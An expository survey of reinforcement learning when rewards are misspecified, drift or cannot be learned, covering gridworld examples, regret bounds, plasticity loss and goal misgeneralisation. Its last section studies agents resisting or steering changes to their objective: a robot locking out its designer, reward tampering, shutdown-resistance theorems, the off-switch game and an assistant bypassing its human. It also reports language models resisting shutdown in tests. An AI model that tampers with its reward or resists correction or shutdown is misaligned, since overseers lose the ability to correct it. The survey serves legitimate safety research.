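# Reinforcement learning when the objective changes, is incomplete or cannot be learned

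## What does a reinforcement learning agent take for granted about its objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The person or organisation that sets the reward is called the designer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go or control robots, and it is now a standard stage in training chatbots.

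For some of these methods, there are proofs that the agent will eventually learn the best possible behaviour according to the reward. The proofs do not establish whether the reward was the right one.

### A grid with a goal and two pits

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent moves through a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner, and the goal is in the bottom-right. Two cells are pits and two are walls. The agent receives a reward of +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit and −0.1 for every other step. Reaching the goal or falling into a pit ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish.

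The agent's cell is the state, and the four moves are the actions. Transition probabilities describe where each action leads. In this grid the outcome is certain, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. States, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

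The return is the total reward over an episode. The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps, so its return is 10 − 7 × 0.1 = 9.3. Most work discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With Jueng's γ of 0.95, the goal's +10 is worth 6.98 at the start and the step penalties subtract 0.60, so the discounted return is 6.38. This is the value of the starting cell under the best policy, meaning the discounted return an agent following that policy can expect from there. The discount factor is part of the objective. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Jueng's agents never learned to reach the goal.

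An agent that knew the transitions and the reward function could compute the best policy without moving. A Q-learner starts with neither. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state and action, which estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step takes the agent from s to a new state s′ with reward r, and the agent then corrects one entry:

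Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry for the new state, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Jueng's default is 0.3. Every entry starts at zero, so when the agent first reaches the goal, the entry for that last move rises from 0 to 3. On a later visit to the cell before it, the move towards the goal has a target of −0.1 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.75, and an entry still at zero rises to about 0.83. Value spreads backwards from the goal in this way, one cell per visit. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but 30% of the time it picks at random, because it can't improve its estimate for an action without trying it.

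*Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis (Ding, 2026), explains that in a finite MDP with discounting and bounded rewards, the table converges with probability one to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace (its sum over time is infinite, but the sum of its squares is finite). Jueng ran 50,000 episodes with a shrinking rate and compared the outcome with the exact solution. Across ten runs, the learned policy chose a best action in 98.5% of cells, and the errors were in cells far from the start, which the agent seldom visited.

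### Two agents in the same pit

The tool lets students edit the rewards, and an obvious experiment is to give the pits a positive reward. Jueng set the pit reward to +5 and trained the agent for 600 episodes, and it then walked into a pit in all ten runs. With a pit reward of +20, the agent also walked into a pit in all ten runs, and nobody watching could tell the two agents apart.

The nearest pit is four steps from the start, so walking to a pit with reward P is worth 0.95³ × P − 0.29. That is 4.00 for a reward of +5 and 16.86 for a reward of +20, compared with 6.38 for going to the goal. The two routes tie at a pit reward of 7.774, and above that the best policy is to walk into the pit.

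The +20 agent learned its objective well, but the objective was bad, so more training would only reinforce its behavior. The +5 agent learned badly because the pit was close and ended the episode, and every training episode finished there before the goal's higher value could spread back to the start. This does not contradict the convergence theorem, which requires infinitely many visits, while the agent trained for only 600 episodes. Better exploration would fix the problem. Jueng at first mistook the +5 case for a bad objective, which suggests how easy the mistake is to make even on a grid of 25 cells. The two kinds of fault are also not fully independent, since an edit to the reward caused the +5 agent's difficulty in learning.

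The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the people concerned would want. The proxy reward is the function the agent trains on. Reward misspecification is any difference between the two that can change which policy is best. Reward hacking is scoring high on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy or another stated benchmark.

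Suppose the true reward is the original one, with pits at −10. Measured by its written reward, the +5 agent has a regret of 2.38 and the +20 agent has none. Measured by the true reward, both agents earn −8.86 and have a regret of 15.24. An auditor who checked each agent only against its written reward would send the +5 agent back for more training and pass the +20 agent.

### Fixed, complete, and given or learnable

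Better learning algorithms and more computing power do much to fix poor learning, but bad objectives need different solutions. Objectives go wrong in ways that correspond to three assumptions about the reward.

One assumption is that the reward is fixed. Ding ties the existence of an optimal Markov policy to rewards and transitions that do not change over time. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the standard set-up treats the reward as a static part of the environment. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related habit across the field, where researchers treat learning as the search for a solution to a set task, after which learning can stop.

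The reward should also be complete, counting everything that would affect which policy the people concerned think best. Q-learning converges just as surely when the reward is incomplete, but the designer needs to assume it is complete in order to call the result good. The designer must also be able to obtain the reward, either by writing it down or by learning it from data.

An objective changes when the true reward differs between two times in a way that affects what the agent should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. No single policy is best by the judgement of both the earlier and the later Alice. Adding Alice's current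 state of mind to the description of the state makes the reward function formally fixed again, but as Carroll and colleagues point out, it doesn't settle which Alice's judgement should count.

An incomplete objective leaves out something that people care about, and the omission changes which policy is best. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step, and a box stands in the way. The short route pushes the box to a place where it can't be pushed back, while the longer route leaves it recoverable. A hidden performance function, standing in for the true reward, deducts 5 or 10 points for a stuck box. The agent's own reward does not include this penalty, so the short route earns it more. The two learning algorithms tested, A2C and Rainbow, became good at collecting the visible reward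 in tasks of this kind but scored poorly on the hidden function. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with what the reward omits.

The third failure is harder to see, because every piece of data can be correct. An objective is unlearnable from a given kind of feedback when reward functions with different consequences fit even an unlimited amount of it equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this condition, called partial identifiability, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In Jueng's grid, a flawless expert demonstrating the best route from every cell would behave identically whether a pit is worth −10 or +5, since both values are below the threshold of 7.774, so no number of demonstrations could show which value is correct.

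This ambiguity is often harmless. If the agent only needs to act well on this grid, it reaches the goal under either guess, and the paper's criterion is that ambiguity does no damage when all the candidate rewards lead to the same outcome. But on a larger grid, where the goal is twelve steps from a cell beside the pit, an agent using the guess of +5 would go from that cell into the pit.

It may even be impossible to express what a person wants as a reward. The reward hypothesis is the assumption that every goal amounts to maximising some total reward. According to Abel and colleagues' summary, it requires a person's preferences to obey the four axioms of standard expected-utility theory and a fifth about timing. Under one of these axioms, the person must be able to rank any two outcomes, so no reward function can express the preferences of someone who holds that justice and happiness cannot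 be measured against each other.

### Rewards learned from people

Developers can't realistically write down a reward for "a helpful answer", so they have a program learn one from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the agent's outputs, and the program fits a proxy reward, called a reward model, to their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), where R is the score the reward model gives an output. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The program picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to produce outputs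 that score well.

For a chatbot the state is the user's prompt and the action is the entire reply, so an episode usually lasts one step and discounting drops out. The agent also starts as a capable language model, and training can spoil it. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage:

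reward model's score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the agent closer to its starting policy. The penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward model, but it limits how far the agent can exploit them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also uses a base policy to judge the result of training, and counts a policy as reward hacking if, after training on the proxy, it earns less true reward than the base policy. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

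One system can have all three problems at once. Suppose Alice's assistant learns a reward model from her ratings of the meals it suggests. She may change her mind about health after she stops rating meals. Her ratings may not reflect what the meals cost, though she cares about that too. And they may be equally consistent with wanting to be healthy and wanting to avoid a scolding from her doctor, two aims that would favor different meals once she changes doctors. New ratings would help with the first problem, and asking her about money would help with the second, but more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help with the third.

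### Robust to what?

Robustness usually means something else in this field. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, collect definitions going back to the first use of the term, and most concern disturbed inputs, errors in the agent's model of its surroundings, or uncertain transition probabilities. A typical method looks for the policy that does best in the worst case over a set of possible surroundings. The reward function stays the same throughout. Leike and colleagues draw the line in the same place: they speak of a robustness problem when the visible reward and the hidden performance function agree, and of a specification problem when they differ. (An agent trained on a correct reward can still pick up a wrong goal that shows only in new surroundings, which straddles the line.)

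A method is robust to a faulty objective if its performance on the true reward falls only a little when the reward changes, omits something or cannot be learned. The size of the error in the reward is a poor guide to the size of that fall. On Jueng's grid, a designer could give the pit a reward of +7.7 instead of the intended −10, an error of 17.7 points, and the best policy for that reward would still go to the goal and lose nothing. If the designer wrote +7.8, the best policy would go into the pit and lose 15.24.

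## How does an agent cope when its reward changes or is announced only after training?

An agent that keeps learning can follow a change in its reward, because each new reward corrects its estimates a little. It will always lag behind the change, though, and several theorems quantify how much reward it must lose as a result. These theorems cover non-stationary MDPs, which are tasks whose rewards or transitions change over time, when the changes happen regardless of what the agent does. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) gives the example of a company that sells used cars at daily auctions, where the dealers' bids shift with demand and competition. An agent that can cause the change itself may gain from doing so, which is a different problem.

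### Dynamic regret and the price of drift

Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons for 1,000 steps. Button A pays 1 for the first 500 steps and 0 afterwards, and button B does the reverse. An agent that always presses A earns 500, as much as any fixed choice could earn, so its regret compared with the best fixed policy is zero. But it spent half its time pressing the wrong button. Dynamic regret captures this by comparing the agent at each step with whatever policy is best at that step:

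dynamic regret = sum over all steps of (best expected reward at that step − agent's expected reward at that step)

By this measure, the agent's regret is 500.

The variation budget, B, is the largest change in the reward for any action in any state at each step, summed over all T steps. For the two buttons, B is 1 because both rewards jump by 1 at a single moment. If the rewards had instead slid by 0.001 per step for the whole period, B would also be about 1. Cheung and colleagues use a second budget for changes in the transition probabilities.

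Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a dynamic regret below the order of

B^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the formula leaves out constants and factors for the size of the task. Their proof strings together many short stationary problems. Each lasts N steps, and in each one the best action beats the others by only about 1/√N. It takes roughly N trials to detect a difference that small through the noise, so by the time the agent could know which action is best, the problem ends and a new one begins. The agent therefore loses about N × 1/√N = √N in each problem. There are T/N problems, so it loses T/√N in total.

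Shorter problems would hurt the agent more, but the budget limits how short they can be. Each switch moves the task by about 1/√N, and there are T/N switches, so B is about T/N^(3/2). Solving for N gives (T/B)^(2/3), and substituting that into T/√N gives the bound.

In this construction, the chance of reaching a rewarding state changes while the reward stays fixed. Changes in the reward alone also make learning harder, as Chen and Luo (2022) show in *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* for agents that must reach a goal at the lowest cost. Their lower bound has separate terms for changes in costs and changes in transitions. Changes in transitions can raise the bound more, but even when transitions are fixed, it grows with the one-third power of the change in costs.

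If the reward drifts steadily by b = B/T per step, dividing the bound by T gives a loss per step of order b^(1/3). Because of the one-third power, a drift a thousand times slower reduces the loss only tenfold. Ignoring constants, a drift of 0.001 per step gives a loss of about 0.1 per step, and a drift of one millionth still gives about 0.01. Total regret grows in proportion to T for as long as the drift continues at the same rate.

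This is the worst case, for the hardest problem with a given budget. Many problems with the same budget are far easier. On Jueng's grid, for example, an agent could safely ignore any drift in the pit's reward that stayed below the threshold for walking into the pit.

### Forgetting, restarting and detecting changes

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, where the agent estimates rewards from only its last W steps. A longer window reduces the sampling error, which is about 1/√W, but it also includes older data, which adds an error of up to about b × W if the reward drifts by up to b per step. With a drift of one millionth per step, a window of 100 steps has a sampling error of 0.1. A window of a million steps has almost no sampling error, but the reward may have moved by 1 since the oldest data came in. At 10,000 steps both errors are about 0.01, which is the loss that the lower bound implies.

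An agent of this kind keeps a set of models that fit its recent data and plans with the most favourable one. Cheung and colleagues showed that this can fail in tasks with many states. If the transitions have changed during the window, every model in the set may make some states extremely slow to reach, and the agent then plans badly. The researchers fixed this by enlarging the set. Their guarantee, of order B^(1/4) × T^(3/4), is weaker than the lower bound allows.

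Restarting is a cruder kind of forgetting, in which the agent periodically discards everything it has learned. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) does this with a form of Q-learning and matches the lower bound's dependence on B and T. Chen and Luo restart the estimates of costs and transitions on separate schedules, so an agent whose reward changes often can keep what it has learned about transitions.

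The right window or schedule depends on B, which is usually unknown in advance. A fixed schedule also has more regret than necessary when the reward changes abruptly a few times and otherwise stays the same. With L stationary stretches, the best achievable regret is of order √(L × T), but fixed schedules and windows achieve L^(1/3) × T^(2/3) at best, according to Wei and Luo (2021) in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*. For ten stretches in a million steps, these bounds are about 3,200 and 21,500, again ignoring constants.

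Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, needs no prior knowledge of how often or how much the task changes. It is a black-box method, meaning it wraps around an existing algorithm designed for a fixed task. MASTER divides time into blocks and starts one copy of the algorithm for the whole block, plus others for shorter runs at random times. At each step, the copy with the shortest scheduled run chooses the action and learns from the result, while the others pause. Short runs are meant to detect large changes quickly, and long runs to detect small ones. Each copy also supplies an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. If the rewards fall well short of these estimates, the old policy has probably become worse. If a copy earns much more than an earlier estimate, something better has probably appeared. In either case, MASTER restarts everything.

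MASTER's detection tests are so cautious that they almost never trigger, although the algorithm appeared to achieve the best possible regret without tuning. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that the tests cannot trigger in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, even in the most favourable conditions, or shorter than 143 billion steps when the agent chooses between two options. Until then, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret guarantee is also meaningless for runs of up to 4 × 10^14 steps, because the maximum loss it allows is larger than the total reward available.

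Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) then found an error in the proof itself, which they report in *DARLING*. One step conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of MASTER's random schedule, but still uses the original ones. As far as they know, the error cannot be fixed, and it invalidates the upper bound on regret. The lower bound of Zhou and colleagues has a separate proof.

DARLING, their replacement, looks for changes directly. In occasional probing episodes the agent acts at random, which would be harder to accept in a hospital than in a simulation. The data from these episodes go only to the detector, not to the learning algorithm. The detector records the rewards and next states that follow each action in each state, and the agent restarts if the detector finds a shift in the average of any record. The regret guarantee matches a lower bound that the researchers proved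 for abrupt changes, but it needs two assumptions: the changes must be far enough apart to detect, and random actions must reach every state reasonably often. On ten simulated tasks of 50,000 episodes each, with up to 659 changes on average, DARLING earned more than every algorithm it was compared with, even though almost all of these tests violated the assumptions.

All these methods depend on the agent receiving the new rewards. If Alice changes her mind but her assistant still trains on her old ratings, its rewards stay the same, so a detector cannot detect the change.

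### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The theorems above concern agents that store their estimates in tables or simple linear models. A table can be restarted by setting its entries back to zero, but restarting a large neural network discards expensive training, so developers would rather continue from the network's existing weights, its adjustable numbers. But after long training on changing tasks, networks often become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, which is a loss of performance on old tasks.

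In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a repeating sequence of Atari games, so both the reward and the surroundings changed with each game. Some experiments ran for 50 days and two billion interactions. The agents lost their ability to learn good policies, even for games they had played before. Fewer and fewer of their networks' units were active, and the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, became smaller.

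Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving forwards. They changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did well until the first change and then got worse with each one. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. As an agent's behaviour improves, the data it learns from keeps changing, and that may be enough to cause the problem.

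Together, a penalty on large weights and continual backpropagation largely prevented plasticity loss. Continual backpropagation resets a tiny fraction of little-used units to random values at each step. Why the combination works isn't fully understood. *AltNet* (2025), which also studies resets, states that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory with two mechanisms: training loses independent directions in which it can change the network's outputs, and gradients shrink as training goes on. Its remedy restores gradient size by changing how much stored experiences count in training. This improved learning on several sets of simulated tasks.

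Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but helped to prevent it in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates were unstable, so preserving plasticity alone would not have prevented the failures.

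Most experiments on plasticity loss switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks lose much less plasticity when one task blends slowly into the next. They tested image and text tasks without reinforcement learning. If the result carries over, slow drift would reduce an agent's plasticity less than sudden change, even though the lower bound on regret is surprisingly high under slow drift.

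Larger models seem to lose their ability to learn later, but they still lose it. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on a repeating cycle of eight languages and, after each cycle, tested how fast a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 and 12 million parameters got worse at this after the first cycle, and one with 83 million only after the seventh. The delay grew more slowly than the size of the model. Their largest model had 314 million parameters, far fewer than a current chatbot, and they studied ordinary training on text rather than reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these experiments when a large chatbot would start losing its ability to learn if its developers kept retraining it on changing rewards.

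### Rewards announced after training

Sometimes the designer knows in advance that the reward will change, or hasn't yet decided what it should be. The agent can then prepare.

In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores without any reward to learn where its actions lead. The designer then announces the reward, and the agent computes a good policy from what it already knows. On Jueng's grid, an agent that has tried every move once in each cell has a complete map, so it could plan for a pit worth −10 or +20 without taking another step. But the agent doesn't know in advance which places will matter, so it must explore all those that some future reward could make important. In a large task, most of that effort is wasted.

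Successor features store something between a map and a finished policy. The designer chooses a few measurable features of each step, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. For each action, the agent learns the total amount of each feature it can expect, usually discounted, if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. The value of the action is

Q(s, a) = w₁ × ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ × ψ₂(s, a) + …

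where the ψ's are the successor features and the w's are the reward weights.

Suppose a robot can turn left or right at a junction. The features count letters delivered and pieces of litter collected. Turning left has successor features (5, 1), so the robot can expect to deliver five letters and collect one piece of litter. Turning right has (2, 4). With reward weights of (1, 0), only letters count, so left is worth 5 and right is worth 2. If the designer changes the weights to (0, 1), left is worth 1 and right is worth 4. The robot then switches from left to right immediately, without further learning.

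The method fails if the new reward depends on something outside the features. If the designer starts to care about noise, no choice of weights for letters and litter will make the robot quieter. The method also fails for rewards that are not weighted sums of the features, such as a bonus for delivering at least one letter on a trip. An average of five letters could mean five on every trip, or ten on half the trips and none on the others, so the average doesn't determine how often the robot earns the bonus.

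Successor features are also limited because each set describes only one policy. Suppose a third route, straight on, would yield (4, 4). With weights of (1, 1), it would be worth 8, compared with 6 for each of the others. If the robot never learned the successor features of that route, it will still choose between left and right. All the stored numbers may also be wrong if a road closes.

A reward-conditioned agent takes the reward weights as an extra input, so one network learns how to act under many different rewards. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026), the agent gathers experience under its normal reward but stores the components of that reward, such as progress and energy use, separately. During training, the program recomputes the reward of each stored step. About half the time it uses the normal weights, and otherwise it multiplies each weight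 by a random factor between a quarter and four.

The main aim was to improve performance on the normal reward, and it rose by around 10% on 23 simulated control tasks. The trained agents could also adjust their behaviour to related rewards without more training. Agents that also gathered experience under varied rewards were easier to steer but did worse on the normal task. The reward can combine its components in any way, not just as a weighted sum, but the designer still needs to have measured every component that will matter.

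### CoinRun and the policy that has stopped learning

The agents described so far either keep receiving rewards or are told the new one. A policy that has finished training gets neither and is fixed. If something changes, the agent keeps doing what it learned, which may not be what the reward was meant to teach.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and everything else gives 0. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on widely varied levels, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agents with the coin placed at random, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran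 to the right-hand end.

The reward function was correct and stayed the same throughout, but in the training levels getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent remains capable in new surroundings but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. A confused agent would also miss the coin, so their formal definition separates the two cases by requiring that some other reward explains the agent's behaviour better than an arbitrary rule would. They argue that goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous than confusion because a capable agent can do more damage.

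Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident, and the real agents still reached it slightly more often than that.

Agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more such levels improved them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

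A little variety is not always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The designer also has to know what to vary. CoinRun's levels already varied widely, but the coin was always at the end.

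One way around this is to have a program search for levels that distinguish the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents on levels chosen to maximize their regret. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret wherever the coin is not at the end, so such levels come up more often in training. This can work only if the program can generate them. *CoinRun* (2023) instead let an agent continue learning on levels with moved coins, without any reward. That agent learned to go for the coin, which suggests that seeing levels where the two goals differ can help even when no reward indicates which one is right.

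There is less evidence for language models, and it is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation as a way for general-purpose AI to acquire goals its developers did not intend, but illustrates it with the coin example. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which the language model Gopher had to evaluate expressions and ask the user for any unknown values. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, as if it had learned to always ask something.

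Researchers have since found that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly across many unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralisation as a case of unintended generalisation. The two are only partly alike, because the training reward in CoinRun was correct, while the training examples here are faulty.

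Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether retraining an agent on a new reward replaces its old goal. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them to reach a different object. Afterwards they offered the agents pairs of objects and recorded which one each agent went to.

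The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a simple ranking of the objects predicted about 90% of the preferences held back for testing. After retraining, agents still favoured colours and shapes from their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, retraining strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned a much weaker preference for the new feature than it otherwise would have. An agent retrained from a red cross to a black cross might therefore keep seeking crosses and have little preference for black. Its score on the new task would not reveal this, because every cross in that task is black.

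## Will an agent accept, resist or steer changes to its objective?

The theorems about changing rewards assume that the agent's actions don't affect the change. But an agent that can predict a change to its reward may also be able to affect that change. It may then accept the change, prevent it, or steer it towards a reward that is easier to earn, depending on how it evaluates future outcomes.

Suppose a robot earns a point for every rock it carries to a goal area, and it has ten steps left, enough to carry one rock per step. After three steps, its designer will arrive and change the reward so that only diamonds count. If the robot judges the future by its current reward, letting the designer in is worth 3 points, because it will spend the other seven steps on diamonds. Locking the door takes one step and leaves time to carry nine rocks, for 9 points. So the robot locks the door, even though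 it was never rewarded for preventing changes to its reward. The scores are the same if the designer is coming to switch the robot off.

### Planning for a change or ignoring it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a gridworld in which the designer wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the agent's initial reward favours rocks. Two numbers stored in the grid set the reward for each rock and each diamond, and the agent can flip either one between −1 and +1 by stepping on it. A user in the grid corrects both numbers if the agent passes through the user's cell.

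An ordinary agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so its best plan is to set both numbers to +1 and collect everything. One way to prevent this is to have the agent score every possible future with its current reward function. Changing the numbers then gains it nothing directly. But the agent's later actions still depend on its later reward, and designers can have it treat this dependence in two ways.

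An agent that plans for the change predicts that it will pursue diamonds once the user has corrected it. That would score worse under its present reward, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores the change plans as if it will always pursue its present reward. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes through the user's cell, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

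Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning agents may naturally ignore such changes, because the Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value for the next state, whatever action the agent takes there. Agents trained with some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm that uses the action the agent actually takes next, may plan for the changes instead.

The proof that an ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function needs two assumptions. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score the state of the world rather than the agent's future reward functions. The first assumption would fail if other people could inspect the agent's reward function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. In practice, ignoring agents also don't protect their reward function from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues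 therefore think the better choice depends on whether accidental changes or blocked corrections are more worrying.

Several theorems suggest that the incentive to resist is common. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what would happen with the button pressed.

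Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, concerns whether an agent in an unfamiliar situation will avoid shutdown. Any learned reward that favours shutting down there can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to. This holds if the agent discounts the future only slightly. If there are many such states, most of the rewards that fit the training data equally well would favour staying on.

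Thorstad objects that this treats all those rewards as equally likely, whereas trained systems carry over what they learned in similar situations. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, although the CoinRun agents carried over the wrong lesson. The objection to Thornley's theorem is that it describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, so it could change which outcome the agent prefers. Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests to finish a task, but in the studies Thorstad reviews, clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance.

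### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple mathematical model of the idea that a request carries information. A robot wants to maximise value for a human but is unsure how the human values a certain action. The robot moves first. It can take the action at once and bypass its off switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

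Suppose the robot's belief is that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, the harmful action never happens, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the same way, a person who gets free information before deciding, and uses it well, can't expect to do worse.

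This works only if the human's decision depends on the action's value. If lightning disabled the waiting robot half the time, and the robot otherwise went ahead, waiting would be worth only 2, so the robot would act at once.

People fall somewhere between a faultless judge and lightning. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

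This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it gave the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1e, so it would wait only if the human erred less than about 2% of the time. A robot that was certain the action was good would wait only for a human who never erred. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates a preference. When the human in that model is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

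Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/n)), where a larger n means noisier choices. In the example above, with n = 10, the human wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the robot waits. With n = 20, waiting is worth about 3.9, so the robot acts at once.

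A robot should sometimes ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. Making a robot as uncertain as possible is also a poor way to secure its obedience. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to pick good actions, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

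The robot may also know things that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that it may then bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

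| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human on version 1.0 refuses, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. The human on version 2.0 accepts, so the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and so refuses on version 1.0 and accepts on version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

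The assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. Otherwise, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the best assistant defer less often, as Garber and colleagues found.

### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

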